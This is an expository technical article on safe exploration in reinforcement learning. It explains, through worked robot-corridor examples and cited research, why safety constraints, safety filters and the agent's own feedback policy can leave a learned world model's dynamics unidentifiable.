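# Safe exploration and the identifiability of learned world models in reinforcement learning agents

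## What it means for an agent to identify its environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trying actions and observing what follows. System identification, an older field within control engineering, fits mathematical models to the measured behaviour of machines and processes. When an agent has to work out from its own actions how its surroundings respond, its problem belongs to both fields. Some actions can break a robot or injure a bystander, so designers forbid them, but the agent then cannot use those actions as experiments. Safe exploration is the study of how agents can learn under such limits. Identifiability here concerns whether an agent under these limits can still find out how its environment works.

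A small wheeled robot that carries parcels along a corridor is a simple example of an agent. Its *state*, s, is everything that affects what happens next; for a slow robot on a marked floor, the number of its current cell is enough. Its *actions*, a, are left, right and stay. The *dynamics* are the rule, usually probabilistic, that gives the next state s′ from the current state and action, written P(s′ | s, a). If the wheels slip one time in ten, then P(3 | 2, right) = 0.9 and P(2 | 2, right) = 0.1. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as 1 for each parcel delivered, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. This policy may depend on the whole history as well as the current cell because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026)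 explains, past transitions carry information about unknown dynamics even if the agent sees the state perfectly.

Some agents learn a policy directly from experience and never predict what their actions will do. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to compare courses of action before taking any of them. People now call such a model a *world model*, though Zhu points out that the term also covers video generators and many kinds of learned simulators. For identification, the useful sense is the narrow one, a learned model that predicts what the agent's actions would do. In the simplest case the dynamics are linear, sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + noise, and ordinary least squares recovers the matrices A and B from recorded states and actions. For more complicated systems, engineers fit a neural network instead. Both methods are limited by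 the recorded data, which cover only the actions the agent took and the states it visited.

### Which models, and under which policies

Let 𝓜 be the class of models under consideration and Π the set of policies the agent may follow. The dynamics are *identifiable* if, for any two different models M and M′ in 𝓜, at least one policy in Π gives the recorded data a different probability distribution under M than under M′. A claim that an environment is identifiable is incomplete unless it specifies both 𝓜 and Π, because changing either can make it false.

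The model class alone can make an environment unidentifiable. Suppose the robot's acceleration is k·u/m, where u is the motor command, k the strength of the motor and m the mass. Doubling both k and m leaves every trajectory unchanged, so the agent cannot determine the two numbers separately under any policy, however reckless. Weighing the robot restricts the class to models with the measured mass, and ordinary driving data then determine k.

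The policy that collects the data can also prevent identification. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a study of networks that learn a compact state from raw observations, reports that identification succeeds in the simulated system Reacher when the data sample its states evenly in all directions, but fails when the data come from a goal-directed policy, which keeps the system in a small part of its state space. Similarly, if the parcel robot always goes right in cell 2, its log contains nothing about going left from there. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a recent preprint, formalises this as a condition that, under one fixed behaviour policy, the actions must still vary in every direction once the state is given. Its proof covers linear dynamics with Gaussian noise.

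Authors differ in what they want the data to determine. Zhang and colleagues accept a model that matches the truth up to a rotation of its internal coordinates, because a rotated map with rotated dynamics makes the same predictions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more modest goal. Given an assumed causal diagram and a set of candidate policies, it examines whether observational data determine the expected reward of each policy. An agent could determine those rewards and still be ignorant of much of the dynamics.

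The definition also covers only what the permitted policies *could* reveal. An agent that never chooses an informative policy learns no more than an agent forbidden to use it. This is why control theorists ask for persistent excitation, which means that states and actions keep varying enough for the data to separate the effects of different parameters.

Identifiability in this sense assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't address how long learning takes. Suppose the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.10 under one model and 0.11 under another. Under any policy that keeps it moving, the robot can eventually distinguish the two models, but it needs around 3,600 moves before the gap of 0.01 amounts to two standard errors. Even then, knowing which model is correct may not be useful if the best route is the same at both slip rates.

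Three questions apply to any pair of models: whether permitted data can distinguish them at all, how many samples that takes, and whether the task requires distinguishing them. People easily confuse these questions. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) says that many analyses of safe adaptive control assume that safe operation keeps supplying informative data, which leaves only the speed of learning to work out. It also says that a controller doesn't have to identify the full model, only to distinguish the alternatives that call for different safe decisions. For example, the robot can steer well knowing only the ratio of the motor's k and m.

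### What "safe" can mean

Safety constraints differ in how much they limit the data an agent can collect. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) identify seven common forms and analyze how they relate in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The most popular is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Next to the reward the designer defines a cost c(s, a), and the expected cumulative cost must stay within a budget d:

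E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ d

The constraint limits a policy's average cost across runs (the survey's version also discounts later costs). A policy with zero cost in ninety-nine runs and a cost of 100 in the hundredth therefore satisfies a limit of 1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the learner selects meets the expected-cost limit. That probability refers to randomness in the learning process, and the theorem does not guarantee that any single run stays within the limit.

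A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong at all:

P( the state is unsafe at some step up to H ) ≤ δ

A cost budget can limit the probability of at least one unsafe step, because that probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.01, the chance of any violation is at most 1%. However, a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected number. A robot with a 1% chance of falling into a pit and lying there for fifty steps has an expected number of 0.5 unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar one-way implication for a specially chosen cost and notes that the two formulations are not equivalent.

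A *hard constraint* is stricter still, requiring c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ for all t with probability one. Saligrama treats hard safety as the chance constraint with its allowed risk set to zero.

None of these rules alone stops a robot from driving into a place that is safe but has no way out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore required that the agent be able to return. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible, which isn't true of crashing a helicopter. Under Moldovan and Abbeel's rule, an exploration policy is acceptable if an agent recalled at a random time could follow a return policy that brings it home with at least a stated probability. The agent must use the same return policy for all the worlds it considers plausible. If the way back is through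 the upper door in one world and the lower door in another, the agent knows that a way back exists but can't count on finding it. They also show that safety is a property of policies that can't always be assigned to individual states. In one of their small examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there. Deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check.

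In their simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, this constraint increased the information the rover gathered. Over 15,000 steps, the unconstrained rover reduced the entropy of its height map (a measure of what it still did not know) by only 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater and could collect little new data. With a required return probability of 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and loosening the requirement to 0.70 raised it to 35,975. The rover had a sensor that measured the height of the terrain at a distance, though, and the comparison could be quite different without one.

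When a safety constraint applies also matters. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, most of the online algorithms for the expected-cost budget have either no safety guarantee or one that holds only after learning has converged. Such an agent may take dangerous actions while it learns, and its data then include the results of those actions. Safety conflicts fully with identification only when the constraint applies during training, as in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which requires the constraints to hold almost surely from the start.

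### Acting before the model is certain

During training, the agent doesn't know the true dynamics, so it can't check its actions against them. Instead, it has a set of *plausible models* that the data have not yet ruled out at a stated confidence level. The spread among these models is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data could remove. Randomness in the environment itself, such as the slipping wheels, remains however much the agent learns.

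An agent that plans with the average of its possible models, rather than with its belief over them, can mistake an unsafe policy for a safe one. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or never does, with even odds. In the averaged model, each push has a one-half chance of opening the door, so the agent concludes that it is certain to get through if it keeps pushing, when its actual chance is only one half. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample of this kind, in which a policy is safe under the averaged dynamics but unsafe under the belief they were averaged from. In the Mars simulation, a return requirement of 0.98 computed from averaged dynamics did as badly as no requirement at all. Saligrama requires the controller to satisfy its safety limit under every model that was plausible at the outset, not just on average, though its behavior may change as data come in.

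A *safety filter* is one way to enforce such a demand. It sits between the agent and the machine and replaces any proposed action it can't certify as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) develops filters from statistical confidence in a learned model, and rewrites limits on the state as limits on cumulative cost. Identification depends on the actions that reach the motors, so a proposed action that the filter replaces generates no data about its consequences.

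A cautious agent gives up some reward, and *regret* measures how much. Economists and machine-learning researchers use the term in several ways; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the payoff an agent loses while it gathers data from the shortfall of its final recommendation. In safe adaptation, the usual benchmark is the *safe oracle*, the best safe policy for an agent that already knows the true dynamics. Saligrama defines regret over T steps as the oracle's expected reward minus the learner's. Both must obey the safety limit, but the learner doesn't know the true dynamics, so it must obey the limit under all dynamics that might be true.

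### A corridor with five cells

The corridor's cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The robot starts in cell 1, its wheels no longer slip, and it already knows the outcome of every move among cells 1 to 4. It is unsure only about "right" from cell 4. Under model A, the floor continues and the move leads to cell 5. Under model B, there is a 20-centimetre step down between cells 4 and 5, and the move tips the robot over the edge, where it stays. The models are otherwise identical. Falls are forbidden outright, so a filter replaces "right" in cell 4 with "stay" until it has proof that the move is safe.

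The probability of the robot's log under each model is the probability of the starting cell multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy chose that action given the history and by P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). When we divide the probability under A by the probability under B, the starting-cell terms cancel. The policy terms also cancel, because the policy depends only on the history, which is the same in both products. The transition terms cancel too, because A and B differ only in the terms for "right" from cell 4, and the log contains no such move. The ratio is therefore exactly 1 however long the log is, so an observer who began with 90% confidence in A still has 90% confidence after seeing it.

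Neither a larger network nor a better schedule of permitted moves would solve this problem. A world model trained on the log could reach zero error on it and still predict anything for the missing move, because the log contains no evidence about that move. A prediction of what would follow an action that the robot's policy rarely or never takes is called a *counterfactual prediction*. Zhang and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem in continuous systems, where a small training error can accompany a much larger error in counterfactual predictions if actions vary only weakly in some direction. The corridor is the extreme case because the robot never tries the move at all. The filter blocks the move because model B is plausible, which keeps the robot from collecting the data that could rule B out.

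The dynamics of the same corridor become identifiable under a looser safety rule. Suppose staff pick the robot up after a fall and start a new run, a fall has a cost of 1, and the expected cost per run may not exceed 0.01. A policy that attempts the move with probability 0.01 in each run stays within this limit under both models. One attempt is enough to show which model is correct, and the chance that the robot has made at least one after 500 runs is above 99%.

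A chance constraint could instead limit the total probability of a fall over the robot's whole working life to 1%. Until the first attempt, the log has the same distribution under A and B, so the probability of ever making an attempt is also the same. Every attempt causes a fall under B, so this probability is at most 1% under both models. The models are now formally identifiable, because their data distributions differ slightly. In practice, if A is true, at least 99 robots in 100 will never make an attempt, so they will not learn which model is correct.

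The robot must also be able to return, and cell 5 might be level and safe but lie at the bottom of a ramp too steep to climb. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) let their agent enter a state only if the state is safe, the agent can reach it, and a safe path leads back. By that standard, the robot needs assurance that it can move both into cell 5 and back out before it enters.

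None of this matters to the robot's work if all the parcels are in cells 1 to 4. But suppose it earns 1 per step in cell 5 and 0.4 per step in cell 4, its best alternative. Under B, the robot waits in cell 4 and loses nothing, because the safe oracle would wait there too. Under A, the oracle goes to cell 5, while the hard rule keeps the robot in cell 4, where it falls behind by 0.6 per step for as long as it runs. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time. The impossibility results for safe learning establish the same kind of growth for much less artificial systems.

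More driving won't show the robot which model is right, but a sensor can, given enough readings. Suppose a range finder measures the height of the next piece of floor from cell 4, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 40 centimetres, twice the height of the step. The average evidence per reading, in nats, is the squared difference between the two models' predictions divided by twice the noise variance, or 20² / (2 × 40²) = 1/8. To go ahead if A is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly going ahead if B is true to one in ten thousand, the robot needs about ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats. That is about 74 readings, which it can collect without moving. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated agents also rely on sensing ahead, since an agent that enters a new square in their grid world sees the exact heights of all neighbouring squares. Moldovan and Abbeel regard learning about moves before making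 them as critical for safety.

The other way out is to assume that neighbouring cells behave alike. Turchetta and colleagues suppose an unknown safety score r(s), which must stay above a threshold h and which changes by at most L per unit of distance. If measurements put the score at s no lower than l(s), then a state s′ at distance d(s, s′) is safe whenever

l(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

For the robot, let the score be the number of degrees it could lean further before tipping, and set h = 0. Suppose the measurements in cell 4 guarantee a margin of at least 9 degrees. If the margin can change by no more than 4 degrees from one cell to the next, it is at least 5 degrees in cell 5, and the filter can allow the move. The log is the same as before, but the assumption excludes model B from the class of models because B needs a sudden drop of more than 9 degrees. Methods that extend a certified safe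 region are based on repeating this step from cell to cell.

If L is 10 instead of 4, the guarantee falls to −1 and the robot is stuck again, so the result depends heavily on a number that the permitted data can't confirm. Measurements in cells 1 to 4 might show that a proposed L is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough for the one boundary the robot hasn't crossed. A step in the floor is the kind of break that the assumption rules out without evidence. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every visited state safe is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety score, and they give a discontinuous score as an example. They also assume that the outcome of every move is known and only the score must be learned, which is an easier problem than learning the dynamics. The range finder method also assumes that the readings track the floor in a known way, but the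 robot can test that assumption in cells 1 to 3, where it already knows what lies ahead.

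## Why an agent's own policy can make the dynamics unidentifiable

In the corridor, the robot could not learn about the floor beyond cell 4 because a filter blocked the one informative move. An agent that controls its environment well can have the same problem even when every action is allowed. A good controller always takes the same action in a given state, so states and actions vary together in the log, and no analysis of the log can separate their effects.

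### What the log has to contain

Suppose the parcel robot now drives down a wide corridor and has to stay near the centre line. Let x be its distance to the right of the line, in metres, and u its steering command. Its position one step later is

x′ = a·x + b·u + w

The last term is a random disturbance from bumps in the floor, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_w. The coefficient a is less than 1 if the floor slopes towards the middle, so a deviation shrinks by itself, and greater than 1 if the floor slopes towards the walls, so a deviation grows. The coefficient b is the strength of the steering, and the robot knows neither a nor b.

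Least squares chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of (x′ − a·x − b·u)² over the n steps in the log. Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations:

a·Σx² + b·Σxu = Σxx′

a·Σxu + b·Σu² = Σux′

The sums on the left form the *information matrix* V, whose rows are (Σx², Σxu) and (Σxu, Σu²). The equations have a single solution unless the determinant, Σx²·Σu² − (Σxu)², is zero. That happens when u is the same multiple of x at every step, or when x never leaves zero. Short of these extremes, σ_w² times the inverse of V gives the approximate variances of the estimates. For b it works out as

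Var(b̂) ≈ σ_w² / Σ(u − k·x)², where k = Σxu / Σx²

An observer could predict the k·x part of the steering from the position, so only the remainder, u − k·x, helps to separate b from a. A log can therefore contain almost no information about the effect of steering, even if the agent steered hard throughout.

Persistent excitation turns this into a requirement on the whole run. With z = (x, u), there must be a window length T₀ and a number μ > 0 such that the sum of z·zᵀ over every window of T₀ steps is at least μ times the identity matrix. So no combination of position and steering can go unvaried for long. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses the continuous-time version, which replaces the sum with an integral. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) notes that under this condition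 the error of the learned model goes to zero with probability one.

In an environment with finitely many states, visit counts replace V. The agent estimates P(s′ | s, a) by the fraction of its visits to (s, a) that led to s′, and the information matrix is diagonal, with the counts as its diagonal entries. After n visits, the estimate of a probability p has standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). Adding these errors over S possible next states gives an expected total error of at most √(S/n). With five states and 500 visits, this bound is 0.1. The formula applies to each state-action pair separately, so a million visits to other pairs don't improve the estimates for a pair the agent has never tried. In the linear model, by contrast, data from any position help estimate the same two numbers.

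### Two floors that look the same

Consider two models of the wide corridor. Under the *dished* model, (a, b) = (0.9, 0.5), so the floor slopes gently towards the middle and the steering is weak. Under the *domed* model, (a, b) = (1.3, 1.0), so the floor slopes towards the walls and the steering is twice as strong. The robot steers by the rule u = −0.8x:

dished: x′ = 0.9x − 0.5 · 0.8x + w = 0.5x + w

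domed: x′ = 1.3x − 1.0 · 0.8x + w = 0.5x + w

Any given log has the same probability under both models, so more driving under this rule can't distinguish them. The same is true of every other model with a − 0.8b = 0.5. A longer log gives a more accurate estimate of a − 0.8b but no evidence about which of these models is correct.

The ambiguity matters as soon as the steering changes. Suppose an engineer wants to save battery and reduces the rule to u = −0.2x. If the floor is dished, the robot now follows x′ = 0.8x + w. With σ_w = 0.1, its position has a standard deviation of 0.17 metres, and walls one metre away are six standard deviations off. If the floor is domed, it follows x′ = 1.1x + w. A deviation of 10 centimetres then grows by 10% per step and reaches the wall in about 25 steps, even without further bumps. A long record of flawless driving can't show which of these will happen. (This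 is the linear form of the counterfactual errors that Zhang and colleagues describe.)

The robot can resolve the ambiguity by steering slightly at random. Let it apply u = −0.8x + e, where e is a fresh random number with standard deviation s at each step. The remainder u − k·x is then essentially e, and the standard error of b is

σ_w / (s·√n)

With σ_w = 0.1 and a target error of 0.05 for b, random steering of s = 0.1 needs 400 samples, while s = 0.01 needs 40,000. After those 40,000 steps, the robot's estimate of the closed-loop coefficient, 0.5, is accurate to within about 0.004, because the bumps in the floor provide enough variation to estimate it even without random steering. The error in its estimate of b is about 0.05, more than ten times larger.

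Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.01 to meet a safety limit doesn't reduce the total squared random steering required, n·s², which is 4 in both cases. It only means that the robot needs a hundred times as many steps. Here even s = 0.1 is harmless, because the standard deviation of the robot's position is 0.13 metres if the floor is dished and 0.16 if it is domed, which puts the walls more than six standard deviations away under either model. The robot needs much less data if it only has to tell these two models apart. Their values of b differ by 0.5, and 64 steps at s = 0.1 reduce the standard error to a quarter of that difference.

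The excitation can also fade over time, provided it fades slowly enough. In *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, Lai and Wei (1982) proved that least squares converges to the true parameters under a condition weaker than persistent excitation, even when inputs depend on earlier data. The condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of V grows without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the largest. If the variance of the random steering at step t is 1/√t, the total variance after n steps is about 2√n, which grows faster than a logarithm. If the variance is 1/t², the total never exceeds 1.65, and the robot remains uncertain about b however long it drives.

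### Acting and experimenting at once

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control*. Each action both steers such a robot and serves as an experiment, and the best action for one purpose is often not the best for the other. In principle, dynamic programming finds the right balance by planning over the agent's uncertainty as well as its state, so that the value of an informative action includes the better decisions it allows later. But the planning problem quickly becomes too large. Even for the wide corridor with Gaussian uncertainty, the planner must track the position, two estimates, two variances and a covariance. A grid with 100 values for each of these six quantities has a trillion points.

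Certainty equivalence avoids this computation by having the agent estimate the dynamics, act as if the estimate were true, and repeat. Because the agent never chooses actions to gain information, it learns only what its control happens to reveal about the dynamics.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter from a finite set. Each candidate parameter has an assigned control law, and at each step the controller applies the law for its current maximum likelihood estimate. They proved that the estimate converges to a parameter that gives the right transition probabilities *under its own control law*, but the result does not guarantee that this is the true parameter.

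The wide corridor has such a trap. Let the cost per step be 0.56x² + u². The best steering rule is exactly u = −0.8x on a domed floor and about u = −0.47x on a dished one. Suppose the floor is dished but the robot's estimate is the domed model. The robot steers by u = −0.8x and observes x′ = 0.5x + w, just as its wrong model predicts, so it has no reason to change its estimate. Its long-run cost is 1.6σ_w² per step instead of the achievable 1.4σ_w², about 14% more, for as long as it runs.

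The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the floor is domed and the robot assumes it is dished, it steers by −0.47x and expects each deviation to shrink to 0.67 of its size. Deviations actually shrink only to 0.83 of their size, so the data soon contradict the model. This asymmetry is general, because a wrong model on which the agent has settled correctly predicts the results of the agent's current policy. The highest reward possible under the model is therefore the reward this policy actually earns, which can't exceed the true optimum. As a result, certainty equivalence can leave an agent with a model that underestimates the best achievable reward, but not one that overestimates it.

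*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the problem back to Petr Mandl, who showed in 1974 that certainty equivalence finds the true dynamics under an identifiability condition. The condition is so restrictive that even a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, fails it, since playing one machine reveals nothing about the other. That line of work adds a bias towards models with a higher optimal reward to cancel the pessimism. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) applies this bias to linear systems, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) extends the argument to model-based deep reinforcement learning. An agent with such a bias tests a favourable model by acting on it. A strict safety rule permits this only when the action is also safe under the unfavourable models that remain plausible.

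Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, proved that incomplete learning can occur even with no bounds on the control, which researchers had long suspected of causing it. In problems such as a seller setting prices while estimating how demand responds, the estimates converge with positive probability to a point where further observations are uninformative. Small fluctuations in the control prevent this, but similar fluctuations in the unknown parameter don't. Keskin and Zeevi also found that estimating from a suitably chosen window of data, instead of the whole history, prevents it without deliberate experiments.

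### How much experimenting costs

Ignoring constants, random steering of variance s² adds about T·s² to the regret over T steps. It leaves a squared error of about σ_w²/(T·s²) in the estimate of b. Using a slightly wrong model adds regret at each step in proportion to the square of its error, so over T steps the error adds about σ_w²/s². The total regret, T·s² + σ_w²/s², is smallest when s² = σ_w/√T, where it equals 2σ_w·√T.

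Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general. LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is the standard problem of controlling a linear system at minimum quadratic cost. With d_x state variables and d_u inputs, the optimal regret grows as d_u·√(d_x·T), up to logarithmic factors, which rules out the logarithmic regret that others had conjectured was possible. The proof uses the same ambiguity as the wide corridor example. If u = Kx is the best rule for dynamics (A, B), then the dynamics (A − ΔK, B + Δ) produce identical data under that rule for any Δ, but usually call for a different rule. Setting K = −0.8 and Δ = 0.5 turns the dished model into the domed one. A learner that always stays close to the best rule for one model therefore can't discover that it should be using another rule.

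Their algorithm is little more than certainty equivalence with noise. It re-estimates the dynamics at intervals that double in length, applies the best controller for the latest estimate, and adds Gaussian noise whose variance shrinks as the intervals grow. In general reinforcement learning, such undirected noise can do very badly because an agent may need a long, exact sequence of actions to reach an informative state. In a linear system, however, a small deviation anywhere gives information about the same matrices. The result assumes that the learner starts with a controller known to keep the system stable and that the state has no limits. Both assumptions may fail for a robot close to a wall.

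Some ambiguities do no harm to control. In *Controller Identifiability*, a recent preprint on linear dynamics, Liu (2026) asks whether changes in the dynamics that are invisible under optimal feedback also change the best controller. For systems close to a known model, with suitably regular noise, regret must grow as √T if these changes alter the best controller. Otherwise, regret grows only as log T, or stays bounded when the best controller doesn't depend on the unknown parameters to first order. The wide corridor belongs to the √T case, because moving along the invisible line from the domed model to the dished one changes the best gain from 0.8 to 0.47.

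If steering is not penalized, however, the best rule cancels the deviation completely, with u = −(a/b)x. All models that look alike under this rule have the same ratio a/b and hence the same best rule. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026), another recent preprint, discusses scalar systems like this, in which a controller does not need separate values for a and b. Safety may still require those values. The models (a, b) = (0.9, 0.5) and (1.8, 1.0) share the ratio 1.8, but under the weaker rule u = −0.2x the first gives x′ = 0.8x + w and the second x′ = 1.6x + w. An agent could therefore control the system optimally and still be unable to predict whether a weaker controller would hit the wall.

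### What a safety filter does to the data

A safety filter adds another feedback loop. Suppose a shelf narrows the corridor on the right, and the filter replaces the agent's proposal with u = −0.2 whenever x exceeds 0.1. Any random steering the agent adds to its proposals at these positions never reaches the wheels. The applied action is then a function of the state, as it was under u = −0.8x, and the agent can't change this by altering its policy.

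How much this matters depends on what the robot can assume about the floor near the shelf. If that floor could behave differently from the rest of the corridor, the robot has to compare different steering commands at the same position, which it can only do on steps without an override. Suppose the filter allows random steering of s = 0.1 on one step in twenty and overrides the rest. Then only 20 of 400 steps near the shelf are usable, and the standard error for the local effect of steering is 0.22, compared with 0.05 without overrides. The robot would need 8,000 steps near the shelf to reach 0.05. If the filter overrides every step, the robot cannot estimate the local effect however many steps it takes.

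If the same a and b apply everywhere, the filter's override can help distinguish the two floor models, because it breaks the exact proportion between position and steering that made them indistinguishable. At x = 0.15, the robot's own rule would give u = −0.12, and both models would predict x′ = 0.075. The filter instead sets u = −0.2, which leads to x′ = 0.035 if the floor is dished and −0.005 if it is domed. With σ_w = 0.1, this 4-centimetre gap provides about 0.08 nats of evidence per step, whereas the unfiltered rule would provide none.

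Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, call a similar effect "free exploration". They study x′ = ax + bu + w, where a and b are unknown and the state must stay within a safe region with high probability. Their algorithm achieves regret of order √T when the noise distribution has wide enough support, and T^(2/3) for other sub-Gaussian noise. Their 2025 paper with the same main title obtains √T for all sub-Gaussian noise. Its benchmark is a controller that follows a linear rule except when the expected next state would cross a limit. Either the limits affect this controller enough to speed up learning, or they are so loose that the problem is nearly unconstrained. Both papers cover one-dimensional linear systems, where observations at the limit also help predict the dynamics in the interior. In a tabular problem,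 where each state and action is learned separately, an override would give the agent information only about the overriding action in that state.

A safety filter that learns its own model can stay overly cautious, because cautious behaviour may not produce the data needed to improve the model. The filter in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* keeps a margin for model error that depends on the inverse square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. Under persistent excitation, the margin shrinks until it covers only random disturbances. If cautious behaviour keeps that eigenvalue small, the margin stays wide and the behaviour stays cautious. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* proves that its controller is safe without persistent excitation, but the allowance for uncertainty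 may then remain large, so an agent can stay safe indefinitely without learning anything that would let it do more.

What a world model learns also depends on whether the agent records the actions it proposed or the ones the safety filter applied. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from their current policy, must store the proposed action. This makes sense for a policy that will always run behind the same filter, but a world model trained on such records would learn the dynamics and the filter as one system. In the five-cell corridor, it would learn that "right" from cell 4 leaves the robot in cell 4, which is true only while the filter is in place. Storing the applied action avoids this false prediction but doesn't supply the missing data.

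### Experiments on training behind a filter

In published experiments, filters usually make agents learn their tasks faster. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated Crazyflie drone to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, using proximal policy optimization, a common method that learns a policy without a model of the dynamics. Agents trained with a filter and safe starting positions reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents with neither. When training also penalized the filter's corrections, the drone violated constraints on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% in standard training. Its final return with the filter on was 214.1 out of a possible 250, compared with 200.2 for the standard agent with the same filter.

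Without the filter, the return of the agent that had scored 214.1 fell to 31.2, while the standard agent's rose to 222.1. The training reward included a penalty for each correction by the filter. Another agent, also trained behind the filter but with ten times the penalty, scored 210.7 both with and without it, although its results varied much more without it. The heavier penalty gave this agent a reason to propose actions that needed no correction. The first agent's lack of experience with the consequences of its own proposals may therefore not be the only reason its return fell. All the agents violated constraints once the filter was removed.

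*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster convergence and higher average rewards for a drifting car. The filter altered the planner's proposals heavily early in training but had little to correct later, because the planner had stopped proposing the actions that the filter would block. The later data may therefore contain no more evidence about those actions than the earlier data did.

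*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce long-run performance. The ideal filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems of the kind studied in the paper also converges with this filter in place, and an optimal policy learned with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. In two tasks with a simulated car, a filter that checked each proposed action by simulating what would follow allowed no safety violations across five random seeds. The car also learned substantially faster on one of the tasks, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the filter concentrating the data on productive, safe trajectories.

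The theorem can hold even when the agent cannot identify the dynamics, because the best safe policy never uses the blocked actions. But it assumes that the ideal filter already exists, and building one requires knowing which actions could lead out of the safe set. Oh and colleagues trained their approximate filters in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Neither their agents nor those of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues learn a dynamics model, so the experiments measure returns and violations but don't show how accurate a world model trained on the same data would be.

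To model the simulated drone for its filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues started with known equations of motion and measured the equations' error by taking random actions from random permitted states. For the real drone, they fitted a linear model to flights by the standard controllers without a filter, so a drone that had always flown with a filter could not have supplied the data.

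## Learning the state and the dynamics together from images

So far the parcel robot has known its position. Suppose it now has only a camera, and each image o is an unknown function of the state, o = g(z), where z includes the robot's position, its heading and anything else that affects the picture. From a log of images and actions, the robot has to learn an *encoder* h and a predictor F together. The encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers. The predictor takes that list and an action and predicts the list for the next image.

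The list gives coordinates for the state, but accurate prediction doesn't determine which coordinates to use. Suppose the robot's true position is z and its learned coordinate is z³. A predictor that takes the cube root, applies the true dynamics and cubes the result forecasts every image as well as one that works with the position directly. The same is true of any other invertible function. However, the distortion can mislead a planner. If the wall is one metre from the centre line, the last ten centimetres before the wall take up 27% of the learned distance and the first ten take up 0.1%, so a planner that minimises learned distance would barely correct a small drift from the centre line.

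### Why independence does not fix the coordinates

Statisticians call this problem nonlinear independent component analysis. They try to recover hidden variables from a mixture, assuming that the variables are independent and that the unknown function that mixed them is smooth and invertible. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that the solution is highly non-unique if the samples have no order in time.

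*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains why with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. The construction starts with two observed numbers, o₁ and o₂. Among all cases with the same o₁, it computes the fraction in which the second number is smaller than o₂. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever o₁ is, so it is independent of o₁, and the pair (o₁, rank) qualifies as a set of independent components. But replacing o₁ at the start with almost any function of the two numbers gives a different pair that qualifies equally well. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, if independence were the only requirement, any observed variable could count as a component.

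Assuming a particular distribution for the state doesn't help either. If the robot's position and heading, suitably scaled, are independent standard Gaussian variables, we can rotate every point (position, heading) about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. This turns straight lines through the origin into spirals but maps each circle around the origin onto itself. The Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. We therefore can't tell which pair is the real one from images whose time order is unknown.

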